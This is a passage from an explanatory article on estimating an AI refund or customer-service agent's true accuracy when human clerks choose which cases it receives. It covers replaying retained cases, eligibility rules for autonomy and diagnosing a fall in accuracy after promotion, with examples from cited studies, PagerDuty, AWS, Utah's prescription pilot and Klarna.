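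They also tested the extrapolation on predicted risk of misconduct, which they could calculate from recorded characteristics for every defendant, released or not. They extrapolated from the released defendants alone and got a figure close to the average predicted risk for all defendants. A refund desk could run the same test with the value of claims. If a line extended through the average values of the three groups' delegated claims badly misses the average value of all arriving claims, the analyst shouldn't trust a similar line for accuracy.

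### What the comparison assumes

The groups must receive comparable cases. In New York, a rotating schedule decided which judge was on duty, and Arnold and colleagues compared judges who worked in the same courtroom, shift, day of the week and month. A refund desk comes close to this if it assigns claims in turn to whoever is free, but not if it gives angry customers to its senior clerks. The analyst should check that the claims *arriving* at each group have similar types, values and channels, and compare clerks within the same shift if the night shift gets different customers.

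*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers judged a new customer-service agent right in 89.5% of 1,508 sessions and an older system right in 79.0% of another 1,508. Customers reached the two systems by different routes, so Wu and colleagues treat the 10.5-point difference as descriptive and do not credit all of it to the new agent.

All clerks must also rank cases by difficulty in the same order and differ only in where they stop delegating. Otherwise, group B's delegated cases aren't simply group A's plus some harder ones, and the 87% isn't the agent's accuracy on any real batch. Economists who compare judges or patent examiners make the same assumption and call it *monotonicity*. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt it. People may weigh several criteria differently, as when one clerk worries about large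 sums and another about angry customers. They may also differ in skill, so a less skilled clerk delegates some hard claims by mistake. The paper cites research in which differences in skill explained about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency.

The 89.0% limit holds only if the shared order also ranks cases by how difficult they are for the agent. The fall in accuracy from 97% to 87% to 71% suggests that it does so far. But if all three groups keep the last ten cases because the sums are large, and large claims are no harder for the agent, its accuracy on those cases could be above 71%.

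The record can expose some failures of these assumptions. If two groups both delegate 75% of comparable cases in the same order, they delegate the same kinds of case, so the agent should be about equally accurate for both. If it were 95% accurate for one and 90% for the other, on thousands of cases, at least one assumption would be wrong. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) also tests whether the effects implied by differences between judges are possible. If the agent's accuracy for group C were 78%, it would get 70.2 right answers per 100 arriving cases, fewer than for group B. That would require a negative number of right answers on the cases that group C delegates and group B doesn't, which is impossible.

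Such tests can't prove that the assumptions hold, and a slight failure doesn't always ruin the estimate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe a study of courts where several judges heard the same case, so researchers could compare their rankings directly. The judges ranked cases differently, but not enough to bias the results much.

Differences between clerks must also affect the agent's accuracy only through which cases the clerks delegate. If the clerks in group C write helpful notes for the agent before handing over a claim, the agent's 91% accuracy is partly due to those notes.

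The accuracy figures for the added batches are also much less precise than the averages. With 1,000 arriving cases in each group, the 71% could be off by about 15 points in either direction, and with 10,000 by about 5. A company might compare individual clerks to get more variation, but each case then noticeably affects its own clerk's delegation rate, which brings back some of the selection bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend a method that leaves each case out when calculating the rate used for that case. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) is a practical guide to such comparisons.

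### Replaying retained cases

All these estimates rely on an assumption about the agent's accuracy on the retained cases. In a replay, the company instead measures that accuracy by running the agent on some of those cases without letting it act.

The analyst uses the full list of arrivals to draw a random sample of 200 from the refund desk's 2,500 retained claims. The analyst restores each record to how it stood when the claim arrived, hides the clerk's answer, and runs the current agent on a copy of the company's systems so that the agent can't pay anyone. Graders then judge the answers without knowing who produced them.

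Suppose the agent gets 123 of the 200 right, or 61.5%. Then:

full-mix accuracy ≈ 75% × 95.0% + 25% × 61.5% = 86.6%

The sample's margin of error is 6.7 points, but the sample covers only the quarter of claims that clerks keep, so the resulting margin for accuracy across all claims is about 1.7 points in either direction. With 200 graded claims, the approver can therefore rule out both the measured 95.0% and the reweighted 90.9%.

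A breakdown by type shows why reweighting was wrong.

| Type of case | Replayed | Right | Accuracy in replay | Accuracy on delegated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 28 | 27 | 96% | 97% |
| Ambiguous | 96 | 58 | 60% | 80% |
| High-value | 76 | 38 | 50% | 70% |

The same sample suggests that the agent's errors on the whole queue would cost about $1.05 million a month, compared with the $650,500 that the approver would calculate by assuming no selection within types. This estimate could be off by about $270,000 either way, mostly because it depends on 76 high-value claims. If the cost of errors matters more than their number, the analyst should sample more high-value claims and weight each type by its true share of the queue.

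Wu and colleagues replayed 200 held-out customer-service sessions from a financial platform through several versions of their agent and graded every version by the same written rules. Accuracy rose from 86.5% for the first version to 92.5% for the best. The sessions weren't a sample of cases that people had kept from the agent, so the results measure the agent's improvement but not how much routing inflated its accuracy.

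How the company defines a case can change the result considerably. One version in that study handled 612 of 632 customer messages correctly, or 96.8%, but it handled every message correctly in only 90.5% of sessions. A refund desk that reports measured accuracy per claim should grade the replay per claim too. It should also decide beforehand how to count claims on which the agent asks for a human. Wu and colleagues accept a handoff as correct where their policy calls for one, but an approver who wants to know what the agent can settle alone should count handoffs separately.

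### Problems with replay

The most serious risk is that the restored record contains information from after the claim arrived. A clerk's note may read "receipt checked, fake", or the order history may already show the refund. The agent then copies the clerk's answer instead of working out its own, and scores too well on the claims the clerk investigated most. Besides hiding the final reply, the analyst has to remove every later note, tag and payment from every system the agent can search, and check that the agent hasn't trained on the case or stored it as an example.

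Replaying some delegated claims as well, with the agent's earlier answers removed, can test whether the restored records match what the agent sees live. The agent's live accuracy on delegated claims is 95.0%, so a replay score of 99% on a random 400 of them would suggest that the restored records contain clues to the answers. A score of 88% would suggest that the restoration removed information the agent normally sees.

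A replay can also overstate accuracy if developers have used its results to adjust the agent. Before their main test, Wu and colleagues revised the agent's instructions over three rounds on a separate set of 200 sessions, and accuracy on that set rose from 79.0% to 83.5%. They treat this result as a development check because they had chosen the changes to suit those sessions. A refund desk that fixes failures found in a replay should draw a new sample before estimating accuracy again.

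Conversations are harder to replay than single decisions. If the clerk asked for a photograph of the damage, the recording has no customer reply to a different question the agent might ask. The analyst can have the agent take over at each point in the recorded conversation and grade only its next step, but this doesn't show whether the agent would have reached that point on its own. Another AI model can play the customer, though it may be more patient than a real one.

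Leaving such conversations out would also remove hard cases. Suppose 30 of the 200 claims are phone calls that the company can't replay, and the agent is right on 110 of the other 170. Scoring only those 170 gives an accuracy of 64.7% on retained claims and 87.4% on the full mix. Full-mix accuracy would be 85.0% if the agent got all 30 calls wrong and 88.8% if it got them all right. The approver should see that range, which doesn't yet allow for sampling error.

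The clerk's decision isn't always right, either. If the company marks the agent wrong whenever it disagrees with the clerk, it will penalise the agent for correcting the clerk's mistakes and reward it for repeating them. It is better to have two people grade each answer against the company's policy and a third settle disagreements. If they grade the clerks' answers in the same batch, without names, the company also learns how often the clerks are wrong on the retained claims.

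Some claims will have no clear answer. Wu and colleagues removed 14 of 506 training examples because their labels were unreliable, for instance where one message contained several unrelated requests. Removing such cases is sensible when training software, but in a replay it would make the sample easier than the real queue. The company can instead report two accuracy figures, one counting all the unsettled claims as right and the other counting them all as wrong. If graders can't settle 10 of the 200 claims, the two figures for full-mix accuracy differ by only 1.25 points.

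Randomly assigning live cases to the agent is a stronger but riskier check. Clerks decide as usual which claims to keep, and the system then gives the agent a random few of those. The customer responds to the agent itself, and nobody has to reconstruct an old record. But the agent could make a furious customer angrier or wrongly refuse a $2,000 claim, so a person should still approve each reply and payment. The company should grade the agent's answer before that person changes it.

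## Deciding which cases the agent may handle alone

An approver who has estimated the agent's accuracy on the whole queue still has to decide how much of the queue to hand over. Several organisations have published rules for such decisions, most of them based on how often people accept the agent's work.

### Promotion rules built on approvals

PagerDuty, which makes incident-response software, describes in *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) how it plans to decide which code changes an agent may ship without human review. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets out a design in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* in which an agent gains permissions as its score rises. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a rule in *The Digital Apprentice* for agents that learn from a particular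 professional.

| Rule | Unit promoted | Main evidence for letting the agent act without approval |
|---|---|---|
| PagerDuty | One of 50 groups of code changes, defined by ten kinds of work and five tiers of impact | Enough examples, and a share approved without changes that stays above the group's threshold |
| AWS | The whole agent | A trust score of at least 96 out of 100 over a rolling window of 50 actions |
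| Cloud Security Alliance | The whole agent | Four weeks in which people accept more than 95% of its recommendations |
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | A correction rate below a set ceiling and lower than three review periods earlier, plus a person's authorisation |

None of these rules counts cases that never reached the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance lists automated refunds, within limits, as a suitable use for an agent that has passed the group's 95% test. The invented refund agent scores 95.0%, exactly at that threshold, when clerks choose its claims, but it would score 86.6% if it handled every claim.

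Weber and Taneja's rule also requires the agent's measured performance to improve. The refund clerks caused such an improvement by accident when they learned which claims to take back. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and recommend testing reviewers with planted cases. Those tests would catch a careless reviewer but not a careful clerk who keeps the hard claims.

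AWS's trust score is a weighted average in which accuracy counts for only 25%. An agent with perfect scores for safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency would reach 96 with an accuracy of 84%. Fifty actions is also a small sample. If each claim took one action, about 72% of fifty-action windows on the refund desk would contain no high-value claim. AWS lowers the safety part of the score when operators reject the agent's proposals, but not when a clerk takes a claim before the agent proposes anything.

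PagerDuty's groups are a better unit. If engineers never give the agent database changes, that group has no examples and stays under human review. Within a group, though, engineers may still keep the harder changes for themselves, and the approval rate leaves those out. PagerDuty names selection bias as an open problem, but by that it means that early users tend to be forgiving. It could look for hidden routing by comparing the changes people write in each group with the ones the agent writes. PagerDuty doesn't publish its thresholds, and in July 2026 its system was collecting evidence but not yet making decisions.

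*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the approval rate as approved proposals divided by reviewed proposals. If a case never reaches the agent, the agent proposes nothing, so the case is left out of both counts. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) uses the override rate to promote agents that repair networks. That rate also leaves out faults that an engineer fixes before the agent reacts, because there is no agent action to override.

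*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to closing the gap. Its framework requires evidence that fits what the agent would be allowed to do *after* the promotion, without presuming that old observations still apply. A record of handling small claims would therefore not be enough to justify giving an agent large ones.

### If the routing continues

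A manager could fairly object that the approver should rely on the 95.0% figure rather than the 86.6% figure, because the agent will handle only the claims that clerks pick out as suitable for it. On that view, the clerks' skill at choosing claims is as much a part of the working system as the agent's software.

The manager is right if the same routing continues after promotion. Suppose the clerks still read every claim as it arrives and keep the same kinds for themselves, but no longer approve the agent's replies. The agent will get the same case mix and be right about 95.0% of the time. The company saves the time clerks spent checking replies, but it must still pay experienced clerks to read and sort the whole queue.

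Making the agent autonomous can unintentionally end the routing. If clerks used to take difficult claims in the ten minutes before the agent started, and the autonomous agent starts at once, they can no longer step in. If the company moves some of the clerks to other work, the rest will miss some difficult claims. The agent would handle 8,750 claims a month and get 90.2% of them right if clerks caught only a random half of the claims they used to keep.

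The company also can't simply copy the clerks' judgement from the record of their past choices. Weber and Taneja, whose system learns from a professional's decisions, point out that many different accounts of an expert's method fit any finite set of observations. A clerk who kept 40 claims from new customers may distrust new customers, or may have noticed something about how those claims were worded. Both explanations fit the 40 claims, but they lead to different predictions about which claims the clerk will keep next.

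Medicine has the same difficulty. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reviews a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. The memorandum notes that an urgent care clinician can observe a patient's demeanour and form an overall impression, which a text-based AI doesn't directly replicate.

A written rule is easier to keep than a habit because software can enforce a limit, like the one that kept Alibaba's agent to standard problems, no matter who is on shift. The manager's argument therefore supports writing the routing down, but it is a poor reason to trust a score that depended on unwritten routing.

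### Three possible decisions

The approver can let the agent handle all cases alone, let it handle alone only the cases that meet a written eligibility rule, or keep it under supervision. The table compares these choices for the refund desk, using a rule that admits only routine claims.

| Decision | Claims the agent handles alone each month | Accuracy on them | Errors | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
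| Promote on all cases | 10,000 | 86.6% | 1,340 | $1,054,500 |
| Promote on routine claims only | 7,000 | 97.0% | 210 | $10,500 |
| Keep supervision | None | – | – | – |

Moving the agent from routine claims to the full queue gives it 43% more claims and makes its errors cost about a hundred times as much. These figures leave out the mistakes staff would make on the 3,000 claims they would handle under the rule. Even so, the company would need a very strong reason to let the agent handle every claim alone.

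Under this rule, the agent would handle 70% of the claims, but people would still do 59% of the work, because routine claims took only 700 of the desk's 1,700 hours a month at the old handling times. A company that promised its board a 70% saving will fall short and may press for a wider rule.

Supervision is the right choice if no rule passes the company's test, or if there are too few graded cases to tell whether one does. Clerks who approve nearly every payment may stop reading carefully, but they can still refuse a bad one.

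### Turning habits into an eligibility rule

The retention rates and the interviews with clerks provide a first draft of the rule. Each habit the clerks describe has to be turned into a condition the system can check when the claim arrives. For example, "I keep the angry ones" might become "the customer has already written about this order". Some habits can't be turned into conditions. If a clerk can't explain what makes a story suspicious, the safest rule is to leave that whole type of claim with people.

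The rule should also cover dangers that clerks never had to think about. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact and by whether they can be undone. A refund to a new bank account may look routine to a clerk, but the company might never get the money back.

Utah's prescription pilot shows how to turn experts' concerns into written rules. Doctronic's AI may renew about 190 common medicines. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. Local clinicians had several more drugs removed before the launch. When members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised further concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. For blood thinners such as apixaban, it proposed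 that the AI first ask questions, including about unusual bruising, newly started painkillers and planned procedures, and refer the request to a doctor if the patient answers yes to any of them. These questions don't fully replace an examination, because a doctor might notice a bruise that the patient doesn't mention.

The software that applies the rule can misclassify cases. If it labels 5% of ambiguous claims as routine, the refund agent will receive 100 ambiguous claims a month that the rule forbids it to handle. PagerDuty uses one classifier to read the ticket and the agent's plan before the work starts, and another to read the finished change and correct the first label if necessary. A refund desk needs a similar second check, because a claim about a lost parcel can turn out to include a disputed charge.

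The analyst then applies the draft rule to a month of past claims, including those that people kept for themselves. Suppose the company requires 95% accuracy and tries a wider rule that admits all routine claims, plus ambiguous claims that have no fraud warning and come from customers who have written only once.

| Claims the rule admits | Number | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, delegated by clerks | 6,650 | 97% |
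| Ambiguous, delegated by clerks | 650 | 82% |
| Routine, kept by clerks | 350 | 97% |
| Ambiguous, kept by clerks | 350 | 66% |

The agent was right on 95.7% of the admitted claims that clerks had delegated, so the rule passes on the old record. But the rule also admits 700 claims that clerks had kept, and the agent would be right on about 81.5% of those in a replay. Across all 8,000 admitted claims, its accuracy is 94.4%, and the rule fails. The clerks saw something in those 350 ambiguous claims that the rule's two conditions did not cover. The company therefore has to measure accuracy again on exactly the claims the rule admits.

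After narrowing the rule, the company should test it on new cases, as it would after adjusting the agent. Chatrath and colleagues chose each of their cut-offs on 375 hospital-record questions, then tested it unchanged on another 375. They also required each cut-off to beat its target by five percentage points on the first set. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the cut-offs passed the second test with that margin, compared with only 46% without it.

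### Letting a score choose the cases

A company can have software score each piece of the agent's work and send low-scoring work to a person, rather than relying only on written conditions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a customer-support operation. The agent first suggested actions, which operators accepted or corrected. The researchers used those decisions to train a second model, the *critic*, to predict whether an operator would accept a given action. In the final stage, the agent could carry out an important action, such as sending a message, only if the critic's score was high enough. Otherwise, an operator took over.

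The researchers compared this system with human-only support for a week, assigning about 15,500 customers at random to each. The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, including those in which the customer stopped replying. Operators' active time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds. Graders who didn't know which system had handled each chat found no significant difference in how correctly the chats were resolved.

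This is much better evidence than an approval rate, because the comparison covers both the cases the agent finished and those operators finished. It supports the manager's view that a company can judge the team as a whole, provided the team stays together. It doesn't show how the agent would do alone on the 55% of sessions that still involved an operator. Operators also accepted 87% of the agent's suggested clicks but only 51% of its messages to customers, so an eligibility rule may need to limit what the agent does as well as which cases it gets.

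#### Coverage and error together

A low error rate means little unless we also know what share of cases it covers. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows this with financial questions about company reports. One AI model answered the questions, and another scored each answer and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds. The researchers wanted to release answers without human review while keeping the error rate among those answers below 5%. The table shows how four rules for deciding which answers to release performed on 1,000 questions set aside for testing.

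| Score needed for release | Questions answered without a person | Error among those answers | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.90, three rounds in a row | 86.9% | 8.2% | 71 |
| At least 0.95, five rounds in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% | 44 |
| 1.00, three rounds in a row | 1.3% | 0% | 0 |
| 1.00, once within ten rounds | 25.0% | 1.2% | 3 |

Choosing a rule requires looking at both error rate and coverage. The third rule has the lowest error rate, but it leaves nearly all the work to people. Its perfect record also covers just 13 answers, so its true error rate could still be about 20%. The first rule has the highest coverage but breaks the 5% limit.

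Cho and Sun's method uses graded answers to find a rule that meets the limit, and with enough graded answers it nearly always chose the fourth rule. Average coverage rose from 2.5% with 1,000 graded answers to 24.2% with 5,000, although the AI hadn't improved and the error rate stayed at about 1.2%. With 1,000 graded answers, the method had enough evidence to release any answers in only 3 of 30 runs, and in the other 27 it sent every question to a person. The grades came mostly from a corrected answer key, so the study doesn't include the disagreements that real experts would have.

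The amount of grading needed depends on how close the agent's error rate is to the limit. In simulations with a 10% error limit, Cho and Sun needed 600 graded answers when the true error rate was five percentage points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was one point below. A rule can also meet the limit without the company being able to prove it. On a harder set of financial questions, the method approved no rule under a 5% limit in any of 30 runs, even with 800 graded answers. The strictest rule, which released an answer only if it scored 1.00 within ten rounds, had an observed error rate of about 1.5%, but there were too few graded answers to prove that it met the limit.

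Chatrath and colleagues instead set a target accuracy of 76% for the AI and its human reviewers together, then calculated how many cases people would have to review to reach it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The calculation assumes that reviewers get 90% of their cases right, which nobody measured. On that assumption, GPT-5.4 was right in about 78% of the cases that nobody reviewed, and Sonnet 5 in about 84%.

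GLM-5.2 seemed to need even less help. People reviewed 10.9% of cases, and the team reached 76.2% accuracy. But the lower confidence limit on that accuracy was 72.5%, too low for the model to qualify. An approver should therefore ask for the margin of error along with coverage and accuracy.

#### What confidence misses

The cut-offs in that study relied on the confidence each AI stated in its own answers. That confidence was only a fair guide to which answers were correct, with c-statistics ranging from 0.56 to 0.71 across the 16 systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only cut-off that met the target sent every case to a person.

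A model trained on operators' decisions can do somewhat better than the agent's own confidence. In Borovkov and colleagues' offline test, the critic trained this way had a precision (roughly, the share of predictions that turn out to be correct) of 74.7%, compared with 70.8% for the agent's confidence. But the critic has the same information as the agent, so neither one's confidence score can reflect a warning that only the operator received. The researchers estimated that about 7% of operators' rejections involved something the system could not see or do, such as a customer's photograph, a phone call, or a service failure that operators had heard about elsewhere.

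Staff decisions are also an imperfect guide. Operators in that study rejected 9,370 suggestions, of which an estimated 37.2% were acceptable, often because they preferred softer wording or an optional extra check. A critic trained on those decisions learns the operators' preferences as well as their good judgement.

A refund desk can use the replayed claims to test whether a confidence cut-off could replace its clerks in choosing which claims to delegate. If the agent is as confident on the claims clerks kept as on the ones they delegated, but gets far more of the kept claims wrong, a cut-off won't replace the clerks' judgment. It may still be useful as an extra filter on claims that the written rule admits.

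### A one-page approval record

Utah required part of such a record for its prescription pilot. According to Healthesystems, Doctronic must report each month how many renewal requests it received, how many it accepted and denied, and what the supervising physician decided. The count therefore includes denied requests but not patients who never tried the service, and the state acknowledges in its memorandum an unknown self-selection bias among users. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that after about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

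The record below is for the refund desk, where the company has fallen back on the narrower rule.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| All arrivals | 10,000 claims in the month from every channel, worth $2.55 million |
| Coverage during the trial | 75% of claims, 20% of their value |
| Accuracy on delegated claims | 95.0% of 7,500, graded before any correction |
| Accuracy on retained claims | 61.5% in a replay of 200, with a margin of error of 6.7 points |
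| Estimated accuracy on all claims | 86.6%, with a margin of error of 1.7 points |
| Estimated monthly cost of errors on all claims | $10,500 routine, $64,000 ambiguous, $980,000 high-value |
| Eligibility rule | Routine claims only; software sends anything it can't classify to a clerk |
| Coverage under the rule | 70% of claims, 14% of their value |
| Accuracy on claims the rule admits | 97.0% |
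| Condition for withdrawing autonomy | 13 or more errors in a weekly random sample of 200 admitted claims |

The 97.0% figure depends partly on the 350 routine claims that clerks kept, and the replay covered only 28 of them. That sample is enough here because the agent was right on 27 of the 28, and the rule meets the 95% requirement if the agent is right on at least 57% of the 350.

The withdrawal condition must rely on evidence that will still exist after the promotion. PagerDuty points out that approvals disappear once changes go through automatically, so it plans to have people review a sample of the changes. On the refund desk, an agent that is still 97% accurate would make 13 or more errors in a weekly sample of 200 less than one week in a hundred. If its accuracy fell to 90%, it would make that many in more than nine weeks out of ten.

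The record should also specify who or what acts when the condition is met. PagerDuty leaves that decision to its engineering leadership. Borovkov and colleagues' system automatically switches off automation for the affected kind of issue and goes back to suggesting actions to operators. An automatic switch suits a refund desk better, because a false alarm takes up some of the clerks' time, while a delay lets the agent keep making payments that the company may not recover.

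## Reading a fall in accuracy after promotion

Suppose the company ignores that record and promotes the refund agent to handle all cases. A month later, graders check a random 1,000 of its claims and find 84.0% right, compared with 95.0% under supervision. The company should have expected 8.4 of those 11 points from the harder case mix alone, because the replay had already put the agent's accuracy on the whole queue at 86.6%. Somebody will probably conclude from the fall that the agent has got worse, but only 2.6 points are left for that and every other cause.

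Even those 2.6 points may be due to chance. The margin of error is 1.7 points for the 86.6% and 2.3 points for the new figure, so the difference between them could be off by about 2.8 points. Grading 4,000 claims instead of 1,000 would reduce that to about 2 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the 200 replayed claims, so replaying more claims before promotion would also make a later fall easier to interpret.

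### Rival explanations

If the 2.6 points are real, the company needs to know what caused them. It needs a different record to test each explanation, and it has to start keeping most of these records before the promotion.

| Explanation | Record that would distinguish it |
|---|---|
| Harder case mix | All arrivals in both periods, with accuracy for each type of case |
| Errors that human review used to catch | The agent's original answers under supervision, and a log of what staff changed |
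| A changed model or tool | A dated log of software changes, and a second run of the old replay |
| Changed customers | Arrivals by type, value, channel and wording over time |
| Changed grading | The current graders' verdicts on old answers |

The end of review can look like a fall in the agent's accuracy if the company graded outcomes after clerks had corrected them. If clerks fixed 60% of the agent's mistakes on delegated claims, customers got the right result 98.0% of the time. Comparing that with 84.0% gives a fall of 14 points, three of which come from the end of review. Corrections after promotion can cause the opposite error. Clerks may still deal with complaints, and if they reverse 300 of the agent's 1,600 wrong decisions a month, accuracy in the final records will be 87.0%, which hides the 2.6 points. The company avoids both errors by grading the agent's own answer, before any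 human correction, in both periods.

Ending human review still harms customers, though perhaps not all equally. Alibaba's staff could rescue chats after technical failures but not after customers had become frustrated. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that workers know frustrated customers are hard to win back, so they put in less effort. If refund clerks behave the same way, removing them from review will do more harm in cases with technical problems than in cases with frustrated customers.

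To check for a changed model or tool, the analyst can run the current agent on the same 200 retained claims, of which the agent originally got 123 right. A score of 121 would suggest that little has changed, while a score of 100 would suggest that a software change lowered accuracy. This comparison is more precise than one between two different samples because the claims are identical. It can miss a fault that occurs only in the live systems, such as an order database that times out at night. The analyst should also check whether the promotion changed the information the agent receives. If the agent now starts on each claim immediately, it won't have the notes that clerks used to add in the first ten minutes.

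Accuracy can fall because customers change, even if nobody has altered the agent. If high-value claims rise from 10% to 14% of arrivals and routine ones fall by the same amount, the expected accuracy drops from 86.6% to 84.8%, which would explain most of the remaining fall. The analyst should recalculate the expected figure using the new month's arrivals before looking for a fault. The promotion itself may also attract different customers. People who discover that the agent pays small claims readily may submit more false ones, and those could look like honest claims in every recorded field.

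Grading is especially likely to change at promotion, because clerks stop approving each reply. A company that had used their approvals as grades must find a substitute, perhaps customer complaints or another AI model. To check whether grading has changed, it can mix 300 old answers with new ones, remove the dates and give them all to the current graders. If the graders change 12 old verdicts from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, they are three percentage points stricter than their predecessors, which would be enough to explain the whole 2.6-point fall.

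### Splitting the fall into three parts

An analyst who has graded cases from both periods can apply the full three-part method that Cai and colleagues designed for prediction models moved from one population to another. On the refund desk, the first population is the claims that clerks delegated to the agent while it was supervised, and the second is the whole queue after promotion.

The method compares both periods on a *shared mix*, made up of the kinds of case that are reasonably common in both. If *p* is a kind's share of the old mix and *q* its share of the new one, then:

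share of the shared mix ∝ *p* × *q* ÷ (*p* + *q*)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the analyst scales the results to add up to 100%. A kind of case that is rare in either period gets a small share. For the refund desk, suppose that further grading confirms the 84.0% and gives these figures:

| Type of case | Old mix | New mix | Shared mix | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
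| Routine | 88.7% | 70.0% | 83.8% | 97% | 95% |
| Ambiguous | 10.7% | 20.0% | 14.9% | 80% | 62% |
| High-value | 0.7% | 10.0% | 1.3% | 70% | 51% |

This shared mix differs from the one used earlier to compare delegated and retained claims, because the second group is now the whole queue instead of only the retained claims.

Cai and colleagues write their formula in terms of error. In terms of accuracy, it is:

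fall in accuracy = (before on old mix − before on shared mix) + (before on shared mix − after on shared mix) + (after on shared mix − after on new mix)

The intermediate figures cancel out, so the three parts always add up to the whole fall. The analyst works through them in order:

1. **Harder cases that the agent had already seen.** Keep the old accuracy for each type, but change the old mix to the shared one. Accuracy goes from 95.0% to 94.1%, a loss of 0.9 points.
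2. **A changed link between features and outcomes.** Keep the shared mix, but replace the old accuracy for each type with the new one. Accuracy goes from 94.1% to 89.5%, a loss of 4.6 points.
3. **Cases that the agent had rarely or never seen.** Keep the new accuracy for each type, but change the shared mix to the new one. Accuracy goes from 89.5% to 84.0%, a loss of 5.5 points.

With dozens of features, no table can list every kind of claim, so the analyst uses Cai and colleagues' classifier to estimate the probability that each claim is new, adjusting for any difference between the numbers of old and new claims. The analyst then weights each old claim by the probability that it is new, and each new claim by the probability that it is old. A high-value claim on the refund desk has a 94% chance of being new, so each of the few old ones gets a weight of 0.94 and each of the many new ones gets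 0.06. If clerks never delegated a certain kind of claim, there are no old claims to compare with the new ones, and all of the loss on that kind goes into the third part.

Two of the paper's experiments with US census data show how the first and third parts differ. In both, a model that predicts whether a person has a job did worse on the general population. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, most of the fall in accuracy was in the third part, and training a new model on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, the first part was larger, and giving more weight to the older people already in the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

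Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between those two parts is partly arbitrary. An approver can reasonably add them together and treat the total, 6.4 points, as the loss from a different mix of *recorded* features. The 4.6 points in the second part are much easier to misread.

### When the record lacks what staff acted on

A changed link can appear even if the agent has not deteriorated and the world has not changed. The table breaks down the refund desk's fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under three sets of circumstances.

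| Part of the fall | Clerks had selected only by type | Clerks had also kept the harder claims within a type | The same, and something else changed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases already seen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Changed link | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Cases rarely or never seen | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Total | 4.1 | 8.4 | 11.0 |

In the middle column of figures, the agent, the customers and the grading are the same as before, but the clerks no longer take the ambiguous claims with inconsistent stories. Those claims now go to the agent under the same label as the easier ones, so its accuracy on "ambiguous" claims falls from 80% to 68%. The analyst sees a lower success rate on claims with the same recorded features, which the method counts as a changed link.

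About 2.0 of the 4.6 points in the last column come from the end of hidden routing and the other 2.6 from a further change, so the full drop overstates any deterioration in the agent. A company that attributed the whole drop to a software fault could spend weeks looking for a bug that accounts for little more than half of it.

The main example in Cai and colleagues' paper works the same way. They trained the employment model on people in West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, and tested it in Maryland, where it was right 61% of the time. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. Their method attributed a substantial part of the fall to a change in the relationship between people's circumstances and employment. When they added education and trained a new model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. The apparent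 change in the relationship was largely due to the missing education data.

A more detailed breakdown doesn't remove the ambiguity. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, estimate how much each recorded feature contributes to the parts of a fall. This can show an analyst where to look, but they caution that a feature's contribution to the changed link may reflect measurement error, a different definition of the outcome or an omitted variable. On a refund desk, a different definition of the outcome would be a change in grading, and the omitted variable could be hidden routing.

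They also point out that what looks like a change in case mix can be a change in record-keeping. In their example, an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital does worse on people with heart failure. Some diagnoses may be more common among those patients, while others may only look more common because staff document them differently. The refund desk's analyst could likewise mistake a difference in how clerks and software categorise claims for a change in the claims themselves.

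The missing feature on the refund desk is the clerks' judgement, which the company can still collect. For the first few months, it can show clerks a random sample of new claims, without the agent's answers, and ask which ones they would have kept. The agent's accuracy on the rest can then be compared with the old 95.0%. If only the routing had changed, accuracy would still be 95.0%. If the further change in the example affected kept and delegated claims of the same type equally, accuracy would be about 92.6%. With 1,000 claims that the clerks would have delegated, the margin of error is about 1.6 points, small enough to tell the two apart.

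Clerks' answers may not match what they used to do, since taking a claim no longer means extra work for them. The company can check this by including some claims from the supervised period and comparing the answers with what clerks did at the time. The company should also start soon, before the clerks move to other jobs or forget their old habits.

### Klarna's return to human staff

In February 2024, the payments company Klarna said that its assistant handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats and did the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight, resulting in "lower quality". He also promised customers that they could always reach a human (CX Dive, 2025). That September, *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) relayed a report that Klarna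 had moved marketing, engineering and legal staff into customer service.

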